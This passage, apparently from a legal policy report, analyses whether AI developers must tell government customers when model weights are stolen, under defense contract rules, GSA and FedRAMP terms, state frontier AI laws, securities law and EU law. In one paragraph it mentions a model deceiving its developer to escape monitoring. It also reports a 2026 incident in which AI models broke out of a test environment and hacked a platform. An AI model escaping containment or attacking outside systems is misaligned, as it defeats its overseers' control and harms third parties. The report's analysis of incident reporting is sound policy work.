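The Pentagon did not use ordinary contracts for its best-known 2025 awards to AI developers. On June 16, it announced a $200 million award to OpenAI, which it described as a prototype other transaction agreement. Anthropic described its July award, which had the same ceiling, the same way. Google and xAI received awards of the same size that month, probably in the same form.

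An other transaction agreement is legally binding but is not a procurement contract. Congress authorized these agreements so that the Department could work with companies unwilling to accept all the purchasing rules. The FAR and DFARS do not apply automatically, so the defense clause applies only if the parties include it.

Such agreements may still have to include a reporting duty. A separate Department regulation, 32 CFR 236.4, requires cyber incident reporting terms in all forms of agreement, expressly including other transactions, if covered defense information will be on the company's systems or the company will provide operationally critical support. The terms must match the regulation, which closely resembles the defense clause. If officials wrote those terms into the agreement, the company therefore has a similar reporting duty even though the agreement is outside ordinary procurement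 rules. The duty also has the same limits, so it does not cover a theft from a research cluster with no defense information on it.

The parties could agree to more, such as a promise to report any suspected theft of the model's weights. Outsiders have little way of checking whether they did, because public award announcements give an agreement's value and purpose but not its security terms. One developer's agreement also isn't good evidence of another's. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, mention a public falling-out between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026, which suggests that terms vary with what each company will accept. If a prototype succeeds and the Department moves to an ordinary production contract, the defense clause should then apply.

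### Classified systems

The clause does not cover a theft from a classified deployment, because covered defense information and covered contractor information systems are both unclassified by definition. The Department of Defense added "unclassified" to the definition of covered contractor information systems in 2016, after a commenter asked whether the clause applied to classified contractor systems.

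The National Industrial Security Program sets separate rules for companies that handle classified information, and the 2026 revision of the DFARS expressly left those rules unchanged. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the program's regulation, a cleared defense contractor must immediately report to the Department any cyber incident on a system that the Department has approved for classified information. The report must describe the method of attack and summarize any information from a Department program that the incident may have compromised. Contractors must also report any loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information, however it happened, including by an employee taking a drive off the premises.

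These duties are stricter than the 72-hour rule. The first depends on which system the intruder entered, so it would cover the theft of a commercial model's unclassified weights from a classified system. If the developer had fine-tuned the model on classified files, the weights might well be classified too, and anyone who lost them would have to report the loss.

None of this covers a theft of the same weights from the developer's unclassified cluster. After such a theft, a military unit that relies on the model for its most sensitive work could have no more right to be notified than an office that uses it for scheduling.

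### The 2026 reorganization of the defense rules

The Department reorganized its cybersecurity rules in early 2026 but did not change the duty to report. According to *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, a summary by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, the instructions on covered defense information moved from DFARS subpart 204.73 to section 240.370 on February 1, with only minor changes. The defense clause kept its number, but new contracts list the basic FAR clause on safeguarding as FAR 52.240-93 instead of 52.204-21.

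The Department made these changes through class deviations, the same method GSA used for its AI clause, and Miles & Stockbridge expects the formal rulemaking to take a few years. Until then, contracts will contain a mix of old and new clause numbers, so an agency lawyer looking for the reporting duty after a theft should search for the clause by its title.

A July 2026 revision suspended the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program for assessing whether contractors have the protections their contracts require. That phase was due to begin in November. According to the Department of War, offices may for now ask only for self-assessments at the program's first two levels, although the defense clause's own security requirements still apply. Fewer outside assessments could indirectly affect notice, because a company with poor monitoring may never discover the incident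 it is supposed to report.

### AI security in the defense authorization acts

Congress came closer to dealing with stolen weights in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI systems that the Department acquires. The framework must cover both incident reporting procedures and the theft of AI systems.

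The definitions avoid several of the defense clause's gaps. The protected technology includes "numerical parameters (including model weights)" and other components involved in developing and deploying the system, so weights would be covered without having to qualify as a data set or software. The obligations would apply to any company with a "contract or other agreement" with the Department to develop, deploy, store or host the technology, which appears to include other transaction agreements. A developer that sells to the Department only through a reseller might not be covered, because its agreement is with the reseller.

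Section 1513 does not itself require a vendor to report anything. The Secretary must first develop the framework and then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to make companies follow it. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework is also meant to go into the certification program. The Department has since suspended part of that program. Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework and required only a progress update by June 16, 2026. The July revision of the defense security rules does not list section 1513 among the measures it implements.

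The eventual rules could also be mild. The Secretary has to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues contrast that instruction with a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Hegseth containing the line "speed wins", and they suspect that the Department will favor speed. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, credits it with setting baseline protections against model theft. The framework may require strong security measures and still leave reporting to the existing clause, since Congress did not specify which incidents companies must report, to whom, or how fast.

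The fiscal 2027 act might go further. Section 1501 of the House subcommittee's text, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a program to report, track and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would cover only those arising from developing, testing, buying, fielding or operating AI systems "within the Department of Defense". A theft from a developer's own cluster would not clearly fit that description. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, called the program the first of its kind but found many of its details vague.

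Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a much clearer rule in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Department to put a reporting clause in its agreements with companies that develop or provide frontier models for it. The clause would cover theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, and credible evidence of an attempt. The company would have 72 hours from discovery to send a first report stating whether anyone had accessed or removed the weights and assessing the effect on the Department's work. The Secretary would then pass the report to the contracting officer, the Department's AI and information offices, the National Security Agency's AI security center and Cyber Command, among others.

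The bill would apply even if the intruder never touched government data or a government system. It would also apply to existing agreements, which the Department would have to amend within 90 days of enactment. Its main limit is that the Secretary decides which models count as frontier models.

None of these proposals was law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 act. The full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Gillibrand's bill had gone to that committee in June. A military customer cannot rely on either proposal unless Congress enacts it.

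### The four cases for a military customer

In Case A, the developer probably has no duty to tell the Department. The research cluster holds no government data and the general-purpose weights are not covered defense information, so the cluster is not a covered system. Copying the weights also does not interrupt any operationally critical service. The answer is the same if the Department uses the model under an other transaction agreement or on a classified network, unless the parties agreed to something broader. Gillibrand's bill is the only measure before Congress that would clearly change this result.

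In Case B, the Department should receive a report if its staff send controlled unclassified information through the cloud region, because the intruder affected a system that handles covered defense information. Nobody has to prove that the intruder read it. The duty may come from the separate defense cloud clause, depending on who runs the service and for whom. If the region is classified, the industrial security rules require an immediate report instead. The Department's claim to a report is weakest if it bought a standard product without the clause, or if its staff used the model only for public material.

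The Department has its strongest claim to notice in Case C. Weights fine-tuned on controlled military documents are likely to be covered defense information themselves, which makes the system that stores them a covered system wherever it is. The developer must report the theft within 72 hours, even if the original documents were on another machine and nobody has yet extracted any of their text from the model. This argument is much weaker if the training files were public. Other military offices that use the general version have no separate claim to notice, but they may learn of the theft from the Department, which can share the report.

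In Case D, the vendor's duty to report does not depend on proof that the weights were copied. A compromise includes a security violation in which copying "may have occurred", and a potentially adverse effect is enough to count as a cyber incident. If the intruder was on a covered system, the vendor must report and preserve its traffic records, which the Department can ask to examine. If the system held only the developer's commercial weights, the clause does not require a report, even if the theft is later proved.

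## How notice passes from developer to cloud host, prime contractor and agency

The GSA clause and the defense clause place their reporting duties first on the prime contractor, but the company that loses the weights may be a different one that has no contract with the government. Lawyers call this a lack of privity. The agency can enforce the contract only against the prime contractor, which can report only what it knows.

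A flow-down term partly solves this problem. It usually creates a promise to the company one step up the chain, so if a developer breaks it, the prime contractor can sue but the agency generally can't. A flow-down can still require a subcontractor to report directly to the government, as the defense clause does. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a subcontractor files its own incident report with the Department and gives the report's number to the company above it, which passes the number up the chain to the prime contractor. The prime contractor may therefore learn only that an incident occurred.

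### Three ways to buy the same model

The notification chain is shortest when the agency buys from a developer that also runs the model. The developer would normally be the first to know of a theft, whether the intruder entered the research cluster (Case A) or the government region (Case B). Any notice it owes goes directly to the agency. Notice may still fail to reach the agency if the developer's staff investigating the research cluster don't know which federal contracts contain reporting terms.

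Notice can also fail to reach the right official inside the government. Many agencies order through a GSA master contract, so one purchase may involve a contracting officer at GSA and another at the agency. In its March draft, GSA required vendors to report incidents to "the Contracting Officer" but planned changes to the "Ordering Contracting Officer", so a vendor could have concluded that incident reports went to the officer at GSA. An agency could have protected itself by naming its security office in the order as an additional contact.

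In a second arrangement, the developer licenses its weights to a cloud host, which runs the model in its government region and sells access to the agency. In Case B, the host would probably discover the intrusion first. It would have to notify the agency under its contract and the federal cloud rules, and presumably the developer under the license, since the developer owns the weights.

In Case A, notice could stop at either the developer or the host. The developer discovers the theft, but its customer is the host, and only their private license determines whether it must tell the host. If the license requires notice, the host still has to decide whether a theft from another company's computers is an incident in its own service, which is running normally.

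A model may also run in several companies' clouds. If an intruder copies the weights from one host's region, that host cannot know which agencies use the same model through a competitor. The competitor's customers are no better off than the agency in Case A. Only the developer is likely to know about both hosts, and it may have no federal contract that requires it to warn anyone.

The chain is longest when an integrator builds the model into a product, such as a system for processing appeals that sends each document to a model on a cloud host's servers. The integrator signs the government contract but monitors neither the host's systems nor the developer's, so it would probably be the last company to hear of a theft. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that an AI provider may not know it is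 supporting a federal contract. A provider that doesn't know this would not think to warn the agency.

The agency may not know which model is inside the product either. GSA's March draft gave contractors 30 days after award to disclose the AI systems they used. The June draft required them to disclose every language model and the companies behind it, but allowed 120 days from the start of work if the contract set no other date, according to Venable (2026). An agency with such a list could at least recognize a model it uses in a news report about a theft.

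### GSA's attempts to reach the other companies

GSA's March draft used the term "Service Provider" for any organization outside the contract that supplies, runs or licenses an AI system, whether it does so itself or through others. A developer that only licensed its weights to a host fit that definition. The draft made the contractor responsible for Service Providers' compliance, including their incident reports.

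That wording alone could not bind a company that had not agreed to it. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that the clause was not a mandatory flow-down, but expected contractors to impose many of its terms on their AI suppliers anyway, because they would be liable for the suppliers' failures. Some contractors would have had to renegotiate existing agreements. A small integrator with little bargaining power could have been liable for a large developer's failure to give notice without being able to prevent it.

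In a June draft, GSA replaced the single category with four separate roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that each role had its own flow-down clause and that the prime contractor had to pass on the relevant terms. According to Venable, however, a contractor could instead obtain an attestation that the other company had implemented the requirements.

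An attestation is a weaker basis for notice than a contract term. A developer might truthfully attest in January that it has a procedure for reporting incidents, then decide in June that the procedure does not cover a theft. Unless the attestation also contains a promise to report, the prime contractor may have no claim against the developer.

PSC, an association of government contractors, called the June flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights are published for others to download (PSC 2026). The terms would have to go in a contract between the developer and the company that builds its model into a product, and there may be no such contract. This objection matters little for weight theft, because the weights of these models are already public.

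The final clause dropped the four roles. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. The clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet and oversee these subcontractors, and can show compliance through flow-downs, attestations and records of its vetting.

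### Developers that never handle government data

Like the June incident paragraph, the final clause appears to leave out a developer that licenses its weights to a host and never sees the agency's data. The developer does the kind of work the clause covers, "AI development" on a model that processes government data, but it doesn't meet the definition of a subcontractor, so the prime contractor doesn't have to pass the clause down to it.

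The answer could change if the developer handles government data in practice, for example because the host sends it prompts flagged by filters or because its engineers read the agency's logs to fix a fault. Will reports that the final clause lets support, security and maintenance providers access government data to the extent the contract work requires it. To learn whether the developer is covered, an agency should therefore ask both who runs the model and where the logs go.

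The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, so an agency might argue that best efforts include asking the developer to promise notice of a theft. That argument is weak if the clause doesn't require such notice from the developer. In Case A, with a separate host, GSA's decision to define coverage by data instead of role has probably removed the developer from the notice chain, even though the developer is the company most likely to discover the theft. GSA had a reasonable motive, since a rule about protecting data barely applies to a company that never sees any.

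### FedRAMP's deadlines for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for government use and sets reporting rules for their providers. These rules apply to the certified service, so they would cover the host of a certified service but not a developer that only licenses weights to that host.

FedRAMP is replacing its rules. The older procedure, *Incident Communication*, requires a provider to report any suspected or confirmed incident that may cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to "assets or services provided by the service offering". The provider must notify affected customers, the agencies' security contacts, FedRAMP and, in many cases, CISA within one hour of its main security team identifying the incident.

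A model that runs in a government region is plausibly an asset of the service, so the older procedure would cover Case B even if the intruder had seen no agency data. An agency could argue that the procedure also covers Case A, because the weights in the region are no longer confidential once someone has an identical copy. The host could reply, with what seems the stronger argument, that the procedure concerns its certified service, which nobody entered. The host may also not know about the theft.

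FedRAMP's new rules, *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, are narrower because they require providers to report only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The rules already apply to services seeking certification through FedRAMP's newer "20x" route. They become mandatory for existing services on January 1, 2027, with grace periods, but those services can adopt them earlier.

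The deadline depends on the service's class, which reflects how much harm a failure could do, and on a 1-to-5 rating of the incident's likely effect on agencies. A provider that doesn't estimate the rating must treat the incident as a 5.

| Certification class | First report, ratings 3 to 5 | First report, rating 2 | First report, rating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (low) | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
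| C (moderate) | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| D (high) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The first report goes to FedRAMP by email, to agency customers through each agency's own procedure, and to an online portal. It must describe the incident, its timeline and its effect on federal data, and list the agencies likely to be affected, as far as the provider knows. The provider must then send updates at regular intervals of three hours to one business day until it has resolved the incident.

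These deadlines start only once the provider has decided that the incident is reportable and rated it. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that this may be hours or days after detection. Providers are supposed to evaluate incidents promptly. However, FedRAMP writes that a provider that regularly waits for days does not violate the procedures, though its customers may reconsider using it.

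In Case B, the outcome under the new rules depends on where in the region the intruder found the weights. If the weights were on the servers that answer agencies' questions, the provider could hardly claim that access to federal data was unlikely. If the intruder copied them from a storage system that held only model files, the provider could reasonably conclude that no federal data was at risk and close the matter without telling any agency. The rating scale doesn't account for a theft of weights alone either, because it measures interrupted service and compromised data.

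A contract may still require more than FedRAMP does. GSA's March draft gave FedRAMP's procedures priority in a conflict. Crowell & Moring thought this important because FedRAMP then required notice within one hour, while the clause allowed 72 hours. A host might now argue that FedRAMP's narrower trigger also overrides a broader contractual one, but it can comply with both by making the extra report. FedRAMP also describes its reportable incidents as separate from those that other laws or agreements cover.

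### The defense cloud clause

The Defense Department's cloud clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, covers a wider range of incidents. The current text, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, requires the contractor to report all cyber incidents "related to the cloud computing service provided under this contract". The clause uses the defense clause's definition of a cyber incident but doesn't require the system to hold covered defense information. Case B is therefore reportable even if the intruder took the weights from a storage system with no military files on it.

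The cloud clause belongs in contracts for information technology services, and its definition of cloud computing includes software that runs on the vendor's servers. Unlike the instructions for the defense clause, its instructions do not exempt off-the-shelf products. A military office that buys a standard chatbot subscription may therefore have a right to notice under the cloud clause even if its contract omits the defense clause.

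The cloud clause sets no deadline for the report. A contractor whose contract also includes the defense clause might use that clause's 72-hour deadline as a guide.

The words "related to" also give the Department an argument in Case A, because an intruder has compromised an information system and the stolen weights are the main component of the service the Department is paying for. Under the clause, "Government-related data" doesn't include software and algorithms that aren't uniquely applied to government data, but the reporting paragraph doesn't use that term, so the exclusion doesn't settle the question. A vendor would answer that the clause is about securing the cloud service, which nobody attacked. The vendor's reading is probably more natural, but the Department's argument is stronger than any comparable one under FedRAMP's new rules.

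Even the Department's reading helps only if the clause binds the developer. Contractors must include the clause in every subcontract that "involve[s] or may involve cloud services", including commercial ones. An integrator that sends documents to a developer's servers is buying a cloud service, so the developer should receive the clause and report directly. A developer that licenses weights to a host, however, is supplying software for the host's cloud service. It could argue that the license isn't a subcontract for cloud services, and that the host remains responsible for reporting.

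### From a central office to the agencies that use the model

A report to a central office doesn't automatically reach every agency that uses the model. For military customers, the Cyber Crime Center and the contracting officers relay the report only for the contracts listed on the report form. If several contracts are involved, the Department's components choose one officer to coordinate the response.

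This relay depends on the reporting company knowing which contracts to list. A developer two or three steps below the prime contractor may not know which military offices use its model. Unless someone traces the supply chain, one office in the Department could then have a full account of the theft while the people using the model hear nothing.

For civilian agencies, FedRAMP has changed who reports a cloud provider's incident to CISA. Its older procedure had providers notify both their customers and CISA, and asked agency officials to check that CISA had the report. Under the new rules, the provider tells its agency customers, and each agency tells CISA how the incident affects its own work. FedRAMP explained that providers can't judge how sensitive an agency's data is, and that CISA doesn't otherwise know which agencies use a cloud service. CISA therefore could not have reliably warned every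 user of a model, even when providers reported to it directly.

The list of affected agencies in the new reports should help, but it covers the provider's own customers, so an agency that uses the model through an integrator may not be on it. The host may notify the integrator, which then has to decide whether its own customers are affected. If the integrator's product has its own FedRAMP certification, the integrator begins a second evaluation before a second reporting clock starts.

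In Case A, FedRAMP requires no report to any agency, so agencies have nothing to pass on to CISA. Some older contracts still require vendors to report to CISA themselves, as GSA's March draft would have done. Even then, CISA would have to find out who uses the model before it could warn them, and none of these procedures requires it to do so.

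## Laws that require disclosure to regulators, investors or the public

General disclosure laws can bind developers that have never signed a government contract, but they mostly don't close the gaps that contracts leave. Many require a report only when an incident has injured people, exposed personal information or mattered to investors, and nearly all require the report to go to a regulator or the market. A developer can therefore comply without telling any customers. An agency that uses a model whose weights were stolen then learns of the theft only if the report is public or an official who has read it passes it on.

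### State data-breach laws

Every state has a data-breach law. California's, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, was the first and is fairly typical. It applies to businesses that hold computerized personal information. If a business knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorized person has acquired a California resident's unencrypted personal information, it must notify that resident. Since January 2026, the deadline has been 30 days after the business discovers the breach. A business that must notify more than 500 residents must also send a sample copy of the notice to the state's attorney general.

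The statute defines personal information mainly as someone's name together with a sensitive item, such as a Social Security number or medical information. Login details for an online account also count. The weights of a general-purpose model are a valuable trade secret but do not appear to be personal information, so a company that loses them owes no one notice under this law.

The answer could differ if the developer had fine-tuned the weights on personal records. For example, the model might have memorized claimants' names and medical histories from an agency's appeals. The developer could argue that the thief acquires no personal information until someone extracts it. It would have difficulty arguing that training had encrypted the records, because the statute counts information as encrypted only if a generally accepted security method has made it unreadable. The developer can also test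 what the thief could recover by trying to extract records from its own identical copy of the weights.

California's law also requires businesses that hold personal information belonging to someone else to notify its owner immediately after discovering a breach. When the owner is a government agency, this amounts to a duty to notify a customer, and few American disclosure laws come closer to imposing such a duty. The rule covers only the personal information, so a vendor could describe the exposed records in detail without mentioning the model.

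### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws aimed at the companies most likely to suffer a serious theft of weights. The laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident", and their definitions of that term mention model weights, but the laws are less useful to a government customer than this wording suggests.

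The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has a category for model weights. It covers accessing, modifying or copying out "the model weights of a frontier model" without authority, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

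Weight theft alone is therefore not reportable under any of the three laws. Any injury would come later, from the thief's use of the model, and the developer might never connect it to the theft. Summaries of the laws can mislead on this point. For example, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorized access to model weights as a reportable event without mentioning death or injury.

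The other categories don't fill the gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four categories require actual harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so it might apply if a model copied out its own weights, but not if a human intruder did. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws covered even a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

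Each law also gives developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't meet that definition, even if the developer learns that a terrorist group has the weights.

If a theft did lead to an injury, the ordinary deadlines and recipients would be these:

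| Law | In effect | Deadline | Who receives the report | Sharing with federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Allowed, after weighing security and trade-secret risks |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Allowed, at the office's discretion |
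| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Allowed, after weighing security and trade-secret risks |

None of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell its customers, or the state to tell a federal agency. Federal agencies can't look up the reports either, because all three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymized, aggregated summaries. A state official could warn the model's federal users, but would first have to find out who they were.

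The rules on published safety plans might help an agency more. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to tell customers about a theft, breaking that promise would violate the act. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The agency itself could not sue under the act, which creates no private right of action.

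Lawmakers considered broader wording and dropped it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one amendment to SB 53 narrowed certain incident categories to events that actually result in harm. New York's original act, which the governor signed in December 2025, treated theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor had negotiated an amendment replacing that text with the present definition, and legislators introduced it in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Illinois copied the narrower model when it became the third state with such a law, in July 2026, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

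Congress may still override all three state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House proposal from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also displace state AI laws. Neither appears to have become law. Preemption would take very little away from a government customer worried about stolen weights, since the state laws don't require a report of the theft. It would matter more if Congress replaced those laws with a weaker duty to publish and follow a safety framework.

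The executive branch has not required vendors to notify customers either. In mid-2026, Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would report malicious activity, in return for the lifting of export controls on two of its models. That promise might cover a theft of weights, but the report would go to the government officials who negotiated the promise. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) concludes that neither these commitments nor Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier AI and cybersecurity, requires notice to customers. It advises companies to demand notice by contract.

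### The pending federal rule on critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could cover a theft of weights even if the theft injured nobody and exposed no data. It will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The duty does not begin until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing the rule. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, reporting to CISA is voluntary under this law.

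The final rule may not cover AI developers. According to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 article from Wiley, the government has not released the text, and it is unclear how far CISA has changed its 2024 proposal. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope.

The proposal would very probably have covered a large developer with government customers. According to Venable (2024), its criteria for the information technology sector included companies that "provide or support IT services for the federal government". The word "support" might cover a developer that licenses its weights to a cloud host and never handles government data, a type of developer that GSA's AI clause appears to leave out. A company in a critical sector could also qualify just by being too large to count as a small business.

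The proposed trigger would suit weight theft fairly well. A reportable incident included a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's information system, whether or not the system held anything belonging to the government. In Case A, the intruder has taken what may be the developer's most valuable secret, so the loss should count as substantial. Case D is less clear because, although the company needs only a reasonable belief that a substantial loss has occurred, an intruder's presence near the weights does not always justify that belief.

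A developer might not have to file twice. The U.S. Code's *Title 6 Domestic Security* makes an exception for a company that a law, regulation or contract already requires to report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. This applies only if CISA has an agreement with that agency. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would make the exception available once CISA publicly posts the agreement. Defense contractors are obvious candidates, since the National Law Review (2024) expected many of them to fall under both CIRCIA and the defense clause.

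CISA can still learn of an incident when the exception applies, because a federal agency that receives a company's cyber incident report must give it to CISA within 24 hours, according to the statutory text on FindLaw. But a developer files a defense report only if the defense clause requires one, so a developer that had no duty to report Case A to the Pentagon could not use the exception to avoid reporting it to CISA.

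After CISA receives a report, the U.S. Code requires it to check immediately whether the incident is part of an ongoing threat. CISA can then circulate anonymized technical indicators to other defenders, such as the addresses an intruder used or traces of its malware. These would help an agency look for the same intruder on its own network but would not reveal that somebody had copied the model the agency uses. CISA can share fuller information inside the government, but it has no reliable list of the agencies that use the model.

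### Securities law

Investors have a stronger claim than most government customers to be told about a theft of weights that exposes no data. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing used to announce important events. The SEC's definition of an incident covers unauthorized events on systems the company owns or uses, if they jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or any information on them. A theft of weights easily meets this definition. It is harder to determine whether the theft is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

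The theft is probably material for a company whose main product is the stolen model. When the SEC adopted the rule, it gave harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as examples of a material impact, and a rival with the weights could cause all three. A very large company with many other businesses might reasonably decide that the theft was not material, especially if the model was older and about to be replaced. Government agencies tend to keep software for a long time, so they may still be using a model to process appeals when it no longer matters to the vendor's shareholders.

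The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not of discovering the theft. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but an investigation into whether anyone copied the weights could take weeks before the four days begin.

The U.S. attorney general can postpone the filing by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a further 60. F5, a maker of network equipment, received such a delay in 2025. Theft of a leading model by a foreign government would be a strong candidate for a delay, so investors might wait longest to learn of the thefts that matter most to government customers. The rule does not stop the company from warning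 those customers privately in the meantime, although investigators might ask it not to.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft must comply with the rule because they are public companies. Raising money from private investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for years, does not bring a company under the rule, and neither does applying to sell shares to the public. The duty begins once the company's registration with the SEC takes effect, which an agency can check in the SEC's online database.

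A theft from a private developer may still require a public company to file a disclosure. If the intruder broke into a cloud host's systems, the host would have to consider whether the incident was material to its own investors. The host might well decide that the incident was not material, because the weights belonged to someone else. If the theft took place on the developer's computers, a cloud company that only owns shares in the developer would have no incident of its own to assess.

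An 8-K is public, so a government contracting officer can read it as soon as investors can. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The company does not have to give technical details that would hamper its response, or say which customers use the affected product. A filing that refers only to "certain proprietary AI assets" might therefore satisfy the SEC but leave an agency unsure whether the model it uses was among them.

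### The European Union

European law comes closer to a duty to report weight theft as such. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. On its own, that duty has much the same weakness as the American state laws, because copying a file does not directly cause any of the consequences that define a serious incident. These include death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

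The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines for different kinds of serious incident in its safety and security chapter. A company that has signed the chapter must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

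The more natural reading of the code is that signatories agreed to report a theft of weights even if it causes no further harm. A developer could object that the code cannot enlarge the act's definition of a serious incident, which such a theft does not meet. But the five-day deadline would then have little effect for stolen weights, since it would apply only after someone had been harmed. Signing is voluntary, though it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

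The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, not to customers. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the act allows European authorities to share information with countries that have confidentiality agreements with them. An American agency might therefore learn of a theft in California from European authorities, if the United States had such an agreement and European officials knew whom to tell.

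Another European law, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, does require notice to customers in some cases. Member states put it into effect through their own laws, and it covers cloud computing providers among many other businesses. Article 23 requires them to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Where appropriate, they must also tell the recipients of their services, without undue delay, about significant incidents likely to disrupt those services.

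A 2024 Commission regulation defines which incidents are significant for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's own trade secrets. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet plausibly counts as a cloud provider, and its weights are almost certainly trade secrets. Weight theft alone would then probably require a report to the authorities, as would an intrusion that could have led to theft. A developer that only licenses its weights to another company could more easily argue that it is not a cloud provider.

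NIS2 gives customers a weaker right to notification than it gives authorities, because a provider can argue that copying the weights does not disrupt its service. Another NIS2 rule fits the situation better. When a significant cyber threat may affect customers, the provider must, where applicable, tell them what measures they can take and, where appropriate, describe the threat. A European ministry could argue that a thief who can rehearse attacks on its model poses such a threat, and that the ministry could protect itself by adding human review or moving to another version. This argument is plausible for a model that decides benefit claims but fairly weak for one that drafts press releases.

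Neither European law entitles an American agency to notice merely because it uses the same model as a European customer. But a developer that has told several European ministries about a theft might find it awkward not to tell its American government customers.

### The four cases under general disclosure laws

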